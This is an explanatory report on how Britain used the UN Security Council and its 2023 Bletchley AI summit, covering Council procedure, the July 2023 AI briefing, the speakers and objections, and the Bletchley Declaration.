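# Britain and France on AI: the UN Security Council and the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

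## The Security Council, the AI summits and what each can do

Britain and France are two of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Each has also hosted one of the AI summits, international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of advanced AI. Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and France held one in Paris in February 2025. Over the same years both governments spoke about AI in the Council, and Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023.

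The Security Council has legal powers that the summits lack, but China and Russia hold vetoes there. A summit's host can choose guests and subjects more freely than any Council member can.

### How the Council works

The Council has fifteen members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States sit permanently, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, so any one of the five can veto it. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. *The UN Security Council Handbook*, published by the research group Security Council Report, also describes a "hidden" veto, in which sponsors never table a draft because a permanent member has threatened to vote against it or is assumed to be ready to. As of the handbook's 2019 edition,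 Britain and France had not cast an open veto since December 1989.

Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. Inviting outside speakers is procedural, so China or Russia could object to an AI company's scientist addressing the Council and force a vote, but neither could veto the invitation. Presidencies have held AI meetings under "Maintenance of international peace and security", an existing agenda item broad enough to cover almost any subject.

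The Council's chair, called the presidency, passes from member to member each month in English alphabetical order, so a permanent member's turn comes about every fifteen months. The UN Secretariat drafts the month's programme from business already due, such as reports and the renewal of peacekeeping mandates. The presidency then adds its own events and negotiates the result with the other fourteen members. They usually agree by the first working day of the month. They failed to do so in September 2018 because of a meeting on Nicaragua that the American presidency wanted, and in February 2019 because of one on Kosovo, but both meetings went ahead.

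A Council president can choose a meeting's subject, questions, speakers and chair. The United States did this in December 2024, when it made AI one of its main events, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American diplomats wrote the concept note, a short paper that gives the background to a meeting and puts questions to the speakers. One question was how to limit AI's risks without a patchwork of rules that hampers innovation. The diplomats also arranged for UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University to brief the Council, and for their own Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, to chair the meeting.

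Governments put a minister in the chair partly to attract other ministers. The speaking order helps, because higher-ranking officials speak before lower-ranking ones under the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the compendium of working methods that diplomats call Note 507. But no president can make another government send its minister. Speakers have about five minutes each and do not have to address the concept note.

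Note 507 also defines the types of meeting. In a briefing, invited speakers address the Council and its members may then make statements. In an open debate, any other UN member state may also ask to speak. There is no limit on how many do, if each applies in writing, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that accompanies Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws's book of the same name. A government that wanted all UN members to respond to its ideas would therefore choose an open debate. A briefing is shorter and gives the presidency more say over who speaks.

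Arria-formula meetings are informal gatherings of Security Council members and do not count as formal meetings of the Council. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) traces the practice to March 1992, when a Croatian priest wanted to tell Council members about violence he had witnessed in Bosnia. Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, who held the presidency, could find no formal way to hear him, so he invited his colleagues to the delegates' lounge instead. Any member or group of members can call such a meeting without full consensus. Not everyone attends, and there is usually no official record or outcome. Members have used the format when they could not agree on a formal session, as with climate change in February 2013, and also to prepare for an open debate. They used it to discuss emerging technologies in May 2021, two years before the Council's first formal meeting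 on AI.

Most of these meetings produce only discussion. The two main kinds of text the Council produces are resolutions and presidential statements. A resolution goes to a vote under the veto rule. According to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*, a presidential statement needs consensus, and the president reads it out in a public meeting. Nine votes can therefore carry a resolution over the objections of elected members, while any one of the fifteen members can block a statement.

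Sievers and Daws (2016) point out in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* that the legal force of a Security Council text depends on its content, not its format. Presidential statements can therefore bind, although people often say that only resolutions do. One from January 2015, for example, "demands" that the armed group Boko Haram stop fighting. Still, governments widely see resolutions as weightier, so they put most mandatory provisions there. The closest the Council had come to a text on AI by the end of 2024 was a far milder presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland and adopted that October, in which it promised to consider scientific advances more systematically.

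Unlike the Council, the General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states, gives each one vote and none a veto, and can discuss nearly any subject, including AI for economic development. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, while the Council can adopt decisions that bind every member state.

### How an AI summit works

An AI summit has no charter and no fixed membership. The host draws up the guest list and most of the agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from just before the Paris summit, calls the series an "improvised sequence" and warns that it relies heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and extract commitments. The memo rates the early results highly, including the Bletchley Declaration, the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Organisers of earlier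 summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, so it is a fairly sympathetic source.

Four summits had taken place by December 2026:

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023, hosted by Britain
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024, hosted by South Korea with Britain as co-chair
- Paris, 10–11 February 2025, hosted by France with India as co-chair
- New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026, hosted by India

The next AI summit is due in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that a Swiss minister announced the dates at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026. The Swiss government settled the broad outline by itself the following month, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). No Security Council president has that much freedom to plan a meeting.

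Companies take part in the summits. In Seoul, a group of developers promised to write and apply safety frameworks for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI among them. The Council has no equivalent, since a company's scientist can brief it but cannot sign anything. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments still have the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out, even if the line between their role and that of companies looks blurred.

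The summit texts are not binding. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reported that more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose principles are voluntary. No state has a formal veto, so a government that dislikes a text can leave its name off but cannot stop the others from publishing it. China did not sign in Seoul but did in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined. A host that wants a particular country's signature may weaken the text to get it, so powerful states keep some informal power.

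The AI summits can't compel anyone, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three uses for them: governments share evidence across political divides, reach agreements with companies, and make announcements they might otherwise put off. The American government, for instance, issued its executive order on AI just before the Bletchley summit. Governments have to seek enforceable measures elsewhere. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) looks to the UN's Global Dialogue, a forum the General Assembly created in 2025, rather than the Security Council.

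### Forum shopping

In international relations, forum shopping means taking an issue to the venue that suits one best. The phrase comes from law, where a plaintiff with a choice of courts files in the one most likely to rule in their favour. In trade disputes, a standard example, a government can sometimes bring a complaint against a neighbour to either the World Trade Organization or a panel under a regional agreement, and will compare the rules and the likely judges before it decides.

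This only works where venues overlap and none outranks the others. Scholars call such a cluster of bodies a regime complex. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on a new body that China has promoted, applies the term to AI. Natorski describes how governments added AI to the agendas of existing organisations while also setting up new forums for AI alone.

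The choice of venue can decide whether a text is adopted. In October 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea took a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It passed by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia voted against it, and in the Security Council that vote would have been a veto.

A government can also use both venues at once, getting attention from one and a signed text from the other. We can therefore infer rather little from Britain or France raising AI in the Council. What they tried to get there is more informative, and it can be interpreted in three ways.

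### Three readings of British and French conduct

One reading is that the Council supports the summits by publicizing them. A summit reaches only the people its host invited, and critics can call it a club. The Council puts a government's message before fourteen other members, on the official record. The country holding the presidency can choose expert briefers, ask questions that the summit will then take up and have a minister announce the summit, all without a vote. Before the British meeting of July 2023, Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) read it as part of a wider campaign that included the summit, and expected no outcome from the meeting. Velasco and colleagues later recommended regular engagement with the UN to give the summits more legitimacy.

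The argument that the Council and the summits compete starts with how little influence a host keeps after its summit. The chair passes to Seoul, New Delhi or Geneva, and the next host can change the subject. If the Council took charge of dangerous AI, Britain and France could veto its decisions for as long as the Charter stands. The Council could also bind states, which no summit can. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI stopped short of proposing an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, but thought governments might need one if the risks grew. Even without such an agency, a Council that met often on AI could compete with the summits for ministers' limited time. Velasco and colleagues feared that rival efforts would draw political attention away from the summits.

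The Council meetings may also have had little to do with the summits. The Council deals with war and peace, so its members have reason to discuss AI in weapons, cyberattacks and peacekeeping, whoever is hosting a summit. They discussed technology in peacekeeping in August 2021, before the summits began. Britain and France may also have been concerned with their status. Many other states think their seats are outdated, and the two countries justify them partly by the work they do. By about 2010, they and the United States had divided most of the Council's drafting among themselves, a role known as penholding, and in late 2018 fifteen elected and incoming members wrote to ask for a fairer division. Leading on a new subject is one way to look indispensable. The American meeting of December 2024 gives this reading some support, because the United States wanted an AI event even though it had no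 summit of its own to advertise.

Military AI does not fit that argument neatly, because governments have mostly handled it outside the Council, in a UN expert group on autonomous weapons and a working group on the security of information technology. Russia has objected to anything that might pre-empt those groups, and some Council members doubt that the Council should deal with AI at all. A British or French speech on military AI in the Council may therefore be as much an attempt to extend the Council's role as a routine use of it.

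### Four tests

These readings can be hard to tell apart from a single speech. Four questions help, though none settles the matter alone.

1. Does the state promote its summit in the Council? Promotion favours the supporting reading, but a passing mention costs one sentence and proves little. It means more if the summit shapes the concept note or the choice of briefers. Silence from a government that is about to host would be fairly strong evidence the other way.

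2. Does it ask the Council for a decision or a body that would do the summit's work? That work includes commissioning a scientific assessment and collecting safety promises from companies. A request of this kind would be the clearest sign of competition. Its absence is harder to read, because a government that expects a Russian or Chinese veto may never put its request on paper.

3. Do people, texts or findings pass between the two? An expert who writes for the summits might brief the Council, or a minister might quote a summit declaration there. It matters who did the carrying. If another country's presidency invited the expert, the invitation says nothing about British or French intentions.

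4. Does the state assign the two venues different subjects, such as military AI to the Council and civil AI to the summits? A steady division of this sort would favour a separate purpose. It will rarely be clean, since a commercial model that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs on both agendas.

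## Britain's Security Council debate of July 2023

Britain announced its AI summit and its Security Council meeting in the same press release. On 7 June 2023, while Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was in Washington to meet President Joe Biden, his office announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. It also promised that the Foreign Secretary would convene the Council's first briefing on AI in July, when Britain would hold the presidency.

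The summit was a much larger plan than the Council debate. Sunak wanted governments, AI companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks, including those from frontier systems. He had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. In Washington he planned to stress the work of "likeminded allies and companies" on an international framework. That phrase does not describe the Security Council well, since Russia and China have vetoes there.

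Sunak also seems to have wanted any new institution to be in Britain. A few days before the announcement, The Tribune's *Sunak planning global AI watchdog* relayed a British newspaper report that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that monitors the use of nuclear energy. That was one of several ideas, but the week after the announcement Sunak himself said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to the technology news site Silicon UK.

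According to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), critics of the June announcement doubted the need for another forum because they thought the field was already crowded. Existing forums included the Global Partnership on AI, which Britain had helped to found in 2020.

In the House of Lords on 26 June, Lord Harries, an independent peer, asked the technology minister, Viscount Camrose, whether the IAEA might be a model for monitoring advanced AI, and whether China had responded to Sunak's initiatives. Camrose answered only the question about China, saying he did not expect to exclude it from talks on frontier risks. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

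### Plans for the presidency

The next day James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, explained the July programme to PassBlue, a news site that covers the organisation. He wanted a "serious discussion" of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how international cooperation could promote its safe use. He did not ask for oversight by the Council or any other part of the UN, although PassBlue headlined its article *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023). The only watchdog mentioned in the article is one that Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed.

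Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, presented the full programme to reporters on 3 July. In UNifeed's *UN / UK Presser* (2023), she calls the AI meeting "our signature event this month". She said no country could manage AI alone. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July* records her two examples of what might go wrong: unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons.

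Woodward also said that the Council meeting would let members hear experts and start a discussion, while the summit was where "we'll be able to have a truly global multilateral discussion" (Newsday, *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence*, 2023). This was an odd claim to make at UN headquarters, because the summit's host would choose the guests. Her remarks are some of the best evidence that British diplomats saw the Council meeting as a preliminary to the summit.

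The meeting's format is further evidence of this. Britain held an open debate that month on sexual violence in conflict, but for AI it chose a briefing with three invited speakers, so it did not hear from the wider UN membership before its summit.

Status also played a part. At the same press conference, Woodward supported permanent Council seats for Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, as well as African representation, and said Britain wanted to be "an agent of progress". Massoud (2023), in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, reported that London was seeking a global leadership role in putting limits on AI. A wish to lead would explain the Council meeting and the summit equally well, so it does little to show how Britain meant to connect them.

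### China's meeting in 2021

Britain described its meeting as the Council's first discussion of AI. It was the first formal meeting on AI alone, but China had already brought Council members together to discuss emerging technologies at an informal Arria-formula meeting on 17 May 2021. China organised that meeting with Kenya and Mexico, which were then on the Council, and with help from Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

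The concept note covered AI, digital technology, biotechnology and materials. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), the organisers asked how the Council could use such technologies in peacekeeping and counter-terrorism, how it could keep them from terrorists, and how the UN could narrow the technology gap between countries. The British note of 2023 returned to the first two subjects, and China and Russia took up the technology gap in the debate.

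PassBlue's *China's Agenda for May* (2021) said the meeting was "raising eyebrows in diplomatic circles". This may be partly because China usually tries to keep broad themes, such as climate change and human rights, off the Council's agenda. In *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, Roberts attributes the exception to China's view that states should set the rules for new technology. Many other speakers wanted companies, researchers and civil society to help set them. Russia did not take part.

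China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, reminded the July 2023 meeting that China had raised the subject of AI first. He did not argue that AI had no place in the Council, which that precedent would have made awkward.

### The British concept note

Woodward sent the concept note to Guterres on 14 July, four days before the meeting. Much of the short paper is about AI's benefits. British diplomats suggested that AI could help the UN to monitor ceasefires, clear mines more accurately and enforce sanctions. Mediators could use it to consult large groups of people in their own dialects. The UN refugee agency already had a project, Jetson, to predict where people would flee.

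The section on risks in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023) begins with the subject of Sunak's summit, the dangers of advanced AI. The letter reports that leading experts had warned of more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", that could endanger humanity. It then uses the term "AI frontier risks" for the dangers of new capabilities that the latest advances make possible, with biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction as examples. The examples do not include loss of human control, although the warning about humanity hints at it.

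Other risks were closer to the Council's daily work. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) could spread fear during a conflict or turn people against a UN mission. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of UN peacekeepers said false information severely affected their ability to carry out their mandates. The note also has a paragraph on military AI, but it does not mention autonomous weapons by name.

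The diplomats proposed a modest role for the Council. Its members could promote the use of AI for peace, give experts a platform and affirm the importance of international cooperation. The most practical suggestion was to take account of AI in "relevant mandates and resolutions". For example, the Council might tell a peacekeeping mission to watch for deepfakes when it renewed the mission's mandate. This would let the Council address AI in its existing work, without a new body or a regular report.

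Britain put three questions to the speakers:

- How can Council members promote the safe and responsible development of AI, while using it for sustainable development?
- How can AI improve the UN's work for peace, and what protection might UN missions need from its effects?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI will make conflicts and instability worse?

The last question could have led to a proposal for a monitoring system, but Britain did not offer one. Security Council Report had expected no outcome from the meeting, and the Council adopted no text.

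The concept note does not mention the summit, which counts against the idea that Britain designed the meeting to advertise it, although the note does use the summit's term "frontier". The omission may also have been tactical. A concept note circulates as an official Council document, and a paragraph about a British event would have given Russia an easy complaint. Cleverly could mention the summit in his national statement without that problem.

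The choice of speakers was more closely connected to the summit. In early July Security Council Report expected Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures, to speak. By 14 July Britain had replaced them with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both line-ups paired a leading Western AI company with a Chinese expert. DeepMind and Anthropic had both praised the summit in quotations for the June press release. Zeng was also co-director of a China-UK research centre on AI ethics and governance.

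So Britain's guests in New York came from the same group as its likely guests at the summit. This is only weak evidence for the supporting reading, because few companies were building frontier models in 2023 and almost any presidency would have approached one of them.

### Cleverly's speech

James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, opened the meeting shortly after 10 a.m. on 18 July. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates sent junior ministers, and the other four permanent members sent diplomats. Guterres, Clark and Zeng spoke first, and then Cleverly gave the British statement. The full text is in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

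He started with medicine, productivity and climate change, then explained why AI concerned the Security Council in particular. He said it could strengthen or upset strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers see no advantage in striking first. It challenged old assumptions about defence and deterrence, and raised the question of who is accountable for lethal decisions in battle. It was already changing the speed and scale of disinformation. It could help governments or armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, but it could also help stop them.

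These are Council subjects, but Cleverly then moved to the "global governance of transformative technologies" in general and did not mention the Security Council again. He could have started to give the Council a separate purpose, for example by asking for a yearly briefing or a study of AI and weapons proliferation.

Britain's approach to that governance rested on four principles, which Cleverly, in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, set out as follows:

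- Open: AI should support freedom and democracy.
- Responsible: it should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights.
- Secure: it should be safe and predictable by design, and protect property rights, privacy and national security.
- Resilient: the public should be able to trust it, and critical systems must have protection.

The first two would have been hard to put in a Council text. Zhang said later in the meeting that each country should be able to govern AI according to its own national conditions. But Cleverly was not negotiating a text, so he could state the British position without softening it.

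He then named the eight bodies whose work Britain wanted to build on: the AI for Good summit in Geneva, UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the G20, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe and the International Telecommunication Union. Three of them belong to the UN system or meet under it. The list does not include the Security Council, the General Assembly or the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

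Cleverly briefly mentioned the need to work with companies, then said Britain would host a summit of world leaders in the autumn to discuss AI's dangers and agree on "coordinated action" against them. He did not ask the Council to decide anything. He ended by quoting Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* on taking the tide at the flood.

The autumn summit takes up two sentences in the verbatim record, but the government gave it far more weight in its press release. *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications* presented the Council session as coming ahead of the summit and included more about the summit than about the Council. It quoted the speech at length, including the whole passage on the summit, but left out deterrence, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, added that the summit would agree "targeted,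 rapid, internationally coordinated action".

Clark mainly argued that governments should not leave AI to a few competing companies, and that they first needed ways to test what AI systems could do. He warned that an AI system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons. No standards or even best practices existed for testing frontier systems, so companies knew far more about them than governments did. He welcomed the attention to testing in the EU's planned rules, China's new rules on generative AI, an American risk framework and the coming summit in Britain.

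Clark named the summit as one item in a list and did not present it as superior to the others. His argument still suited the British plan, because he said that policy that started with "grand policy ideas" and no measurement behind them would fail, and measurement was the kind of work Sunak wanted the summit to advance. Clark's company also had a commercial interest in how governments would test its products, although he warned that companies might capture their regulators.

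### Two proposals without a British answer

Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, which would study near-term and long-term dangers and advise Council members. He argued that experts could work more flexibly than diplomats and would find it easier to agree on scientific questions. The dangers he listed ranged from AI-enabled weapons to human extinction, and he insisted that people must make the final decision on nuclear weapons.

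Zeng works for a Chinese state academy, but he told the Council that he was giving his personal view. Zhang thanked him, but neither he nor any other member took up the idea of a working group. Zhang did suggest that the Council study the use and effects of AI in conflicts, which such a group could have done.

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity on AI and named three possible models: the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no power over governments. Because these bodies do such different work, the choice of model would matter a great deal, but Guterres left it open. He wanted the new entity to collect expertise,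 help countries benefit from AI, and run whatever monitoring and governance they agreed on. An advisory board would report on the options by the end of 2023.

He wanted the Council to lead work towards common measures on the transparency, accountability and oversight of AI systems, but he did not ask it to create this entity. He also called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot be used in line with the laws of war.

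Cleverly thanked Guterres and Zeng for their briefings but neither endorsed nor rejected their proposals. His silence on Zeng's working group may mean very little, because he had a prepared speech and perhaps no warning of the idea. It is harder to explain his silence on a UN entity by timing, because Guterres had already said publicly that he would favour a new agency modelled on the IAEA. Newsday reported this two weeks before the meeting, and Lord Harries had asked the government about the same model in June.

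One possible explanation is that Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, and so had little reason to support a UN body that might be based in Geneva or Vienna. He may also have wanted to wait for the summit or for the advisory board's report. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and none of them would mean that Britain opposed the UN.

Camrose explained British thinking more fully in the Lords on 24 July, six days after the meeting. He cited Cleverly's chairing of the Council as a demonstration of British leadership, and said Britain was holding the summit because AI needed global cooperation. Some peers had questioned whether Britain still had the influence to bring other countries together. In reply, he pointed to the summit's mix of governments, companies and researchers. He also listed the G7, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and other forums where Britain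 was active. He did not mention a Council working group or a new UN entity in the speech (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

### Objections to the venue

Several members questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. Brazil made the most careful argument. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out an opening paragraph, then said ChatGPT had written it. He argued that it was too early to treat AI mainly as a security problem, because developers had made it mostly for civilian use and its largest effects on society would probably come from peaceful uses. He said the Council should stay ready to respond to incidents, but the General Assembly was the better place for a long-term discussion because every state has a seat there.

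Brazil also cited the example of an Assembly working group on the security of information technology, which was open to all UN members and about to hold its fifth session. França Danese said the group had made gradual progress despite the political climate.

Ghana agreed that the Council should not lead. Its ambassador, Harold Agyeman, saw many uses for AI in peacekeeping and mediation, and thought governments should tell each other about their military AI programmes to avoid accidental conflict. But he said that writing rules for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake in the technology and rules without a global consensus would do little to contain it.

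Russia's objection was more hostile. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, said that the British concept note gave no concrete argument for a link between AI and international peace and security. He described it as a loose set of technological trends that could apply to any subject. He argued that specialists needed to establish what the risks were, which might take years, and that a Council discussion would duplicate the work they were already doing in the expert group on autonomous weapons and the Assembly's group on information technology.

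Polyanskiy had also asked an AI system whether AI threatened peace. Its answer included cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation in a list, and mentioned that AI could have positive effects. He concluded that the system agreed with him and that the supposed link between AI and threats to peace was artificial. The answer does not seem to support that conclusion, since the list closely resembles the British one.

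His point about evidence was stronger. The concept note described the technology behind its gravest dangers as undeveloped, and it gave no case of a frontier model contributing to a conflict. But people in UN missions were already reporting harm from false information in the peacekeeper survey, and AI could make such information cheaper to produce. If the Council waited several years for specialists to finish their work, the technology would change in the meantime.

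Polyanskiy also opposed any "supranational oversight bodies for AI". This put Russia against the stronger versions of Guterres's proposal as well as the Council debate itself. If Britain had asked the Council for a monitoring body, Russia would have opposed that too.

China, in contrast, accepted a role for the Council. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the progress of others. He wanted the UN to have the central coordinating role, with full participation by developing countries. He did not name the British summit and may have meant American limits on technology exports. Still, Sunak's phrase about likeminded allies described the sort of arrangement that China opposed.

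Zhang's view of the dangers was fairly close to Britain's. He wanted tests throughout an AI system's life and a way for people to "press the pause button at critical moments", and he said leading companies should avoid technologies with serious negative consequences. China's objection was about who would write the rules. An invitation to the summit could partly address that objection, and Camrose had indicated in June that China should have a place in the talks.

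Britain argued that the Council should debate AI because it has primary responsibility for peace and security. AI would affect weapons proliferation, deterrence and UN missions, Britain said, so members should understand it. This argument did not require the Council to govern civilian AI. Brazil and Ghana warned against a larger role for the Council, which Britain had not proposed.

Other members supported at least as much as Britain had asked for. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, noted that the Council already had experience with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Switzerland wanted the Council to monitor AI and take guidance on the law from the General Assembly, which would have partly satisfied Brazil. Malta thought the Council should push for strong governance. France, in a speech mainly about peacekeeping and disinformation, called the UN an irreplaceable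 framework.

The objection from Brazil and Ghana is more awkward for the summit than for the Council meeting. If fifteen states are too few to shape the rules for AI, a summit also includes too few. Britain could reply that the summit would include the companies that build the technology, and that a smaller group might move faster. Cleverly spoke of "the widest coalition of international actors", but he did not explain how countries outside the summit would take part. Britain did not reply to any of the objections before the meeting closed.

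### The missing subject of autonomous weapons

The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a charity that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, complained about a different omission. Its *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023) noted that Cleverly had touched on accountability for decisions in battle but never explicitly mentioned autonomous weapons. Earlier in July, Woodward had told UNA-UK's representative Ben Donaldson that Britain would look at two main concerns, "autonomous weapons and nuclear".

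The complaint is accurate. Guterres, Zeng and most Council members did raise autonomous weapons. Ecuador and Malta wanted bans, while Russia wanted to leave the weapons to the existing expert group. Cleverly also addressed nuclear weapons only indirectly. He spoke of strategic stability and deterrence, but did not take up Guterres's request for agreement that humans must always control nuclear weapons.

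The British ambassador had promised to look at autonomous weapons, but neither the concept note nor the speech at the debate mentioned them. This makes it harder to argue that Britain brought AI to the Council for a separate military purpose, since autonomous weapons would have been the obvious subject for such a meeting.

UNA-UK thought the expert group in Geneva had reached a dead end, and regarded Russia's point about duplication as a common stalling tactic. It asked Britain to raise the issue of autonomous weapons at the General Assembly that autumn and to include it in the programme of the AI safety summit.

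## The Bletchley summit and what Britain brought back to the Council

Britain did not take up UNA-UK's request. The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and autonomous weapons were not on the programme. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, said it would focus on two dangers from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government thought existing international processes could better deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation, and cited work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7, none of which belongs to the UN.

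### The guest list

Officials planned a "small and focused discussion" among about 100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups that had already worked on the subject. About 150 came. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries there. Eight of the Security Council's fifteen members attended, including every permanent member except Russia. Ghana, whose ambassador had told the Council in July that all UN members had an equal stake in AI, was also absent.

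China was the most disputed guest. Cleverly confirmed its invitation in September, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied spying. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat. Cleverly replied that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations" (HuffPost UK). Liz Truss, a former prime minister, was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, 2023). She wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider and to work with allies instead (Chatham House, *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda*, 2023).

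Sunak kept China on the guest list but split the second day into two parallel sessions. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented him in the summit negotiations, told MPs a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that China took part fully in the first day and in a ministers' session on the second. Meanwhile, Sunak chaired the other session, where "like-minded" governments and AI companies discussed testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

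Clifford denied any disagreement with China over testing. He said that Western AI companies did not serve Chinese customers and that Britain did not cooperate broadly with China on security. Whatever the reason, Britain could divide the participants this way as summit host but could not have done so as Council president, because a president cannot exclude a permanent member from a meeting.

### Guterres at Bletchley

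Guterres reached London from Nepal late in the evening of 1 November, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November*. By then the governments had agreed the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration.

Guterres spoke the next day. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (Guterres, 2023), he argued that AI's risks required new solutions but no new principles, because the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already supplied the principles. Companies, governments and others had written more than a hundred sets of ethical principles for AI. These had much in common, but he thought there would be gaps without global oversight. He also pointed out that no African country ranked in the top fifty for AI preparedness.

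A week earlier Guterres had set up an advisory body on AI with members from every region. He told the summit that this body was "truly universal" and added, "Universality means one country or group of countries cannot dominate." The remark was fairly pointed, since only 28 governments had been invited. He wanted the advisory body at the centre of a global network, and said a scientific report Britain had proposed could help inform its work.

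Sunak described the relationship in much the same way. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), he welcomed the advisory body and expected the summit and the British report to inform its recommendations, though a host would be expected to say this to his guest. Neither he nor Guterres connected the summit to the Security Council. In July Guterres had wanted the Council to lead work on common measures for AI, but he did not mention it at Bletchley.

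### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) extended the term "frontier AI" to some narrower systems that could do as much harm as the leading general-purpose models. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from misuse or from systems that did not follow human intentions. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

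They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies suited to them, including tests of AI models. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities.

The declaration is vague about other institutions. The phrase "existing international fora" occurs four times, but the only meetings the signatories named were future AI safety summits. The United Nations appears once, in the title of its Sustainable Development Goals. This probably made it easier for the United States to sign and for China, which wanted the UN to have the central role, to sign as well.

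The table compares the risks in the Declaration with those that British diplomats and ministers had raised in the Council in July.

| Risk | Woodward's concept note | Cleverly's speech | The Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Yes | Only as part of weapons of mass destruction | Yes, a special concern |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes, a special concern |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | No |
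| Disinformation | Yes, including harm to UN missions | Yes | Yes |
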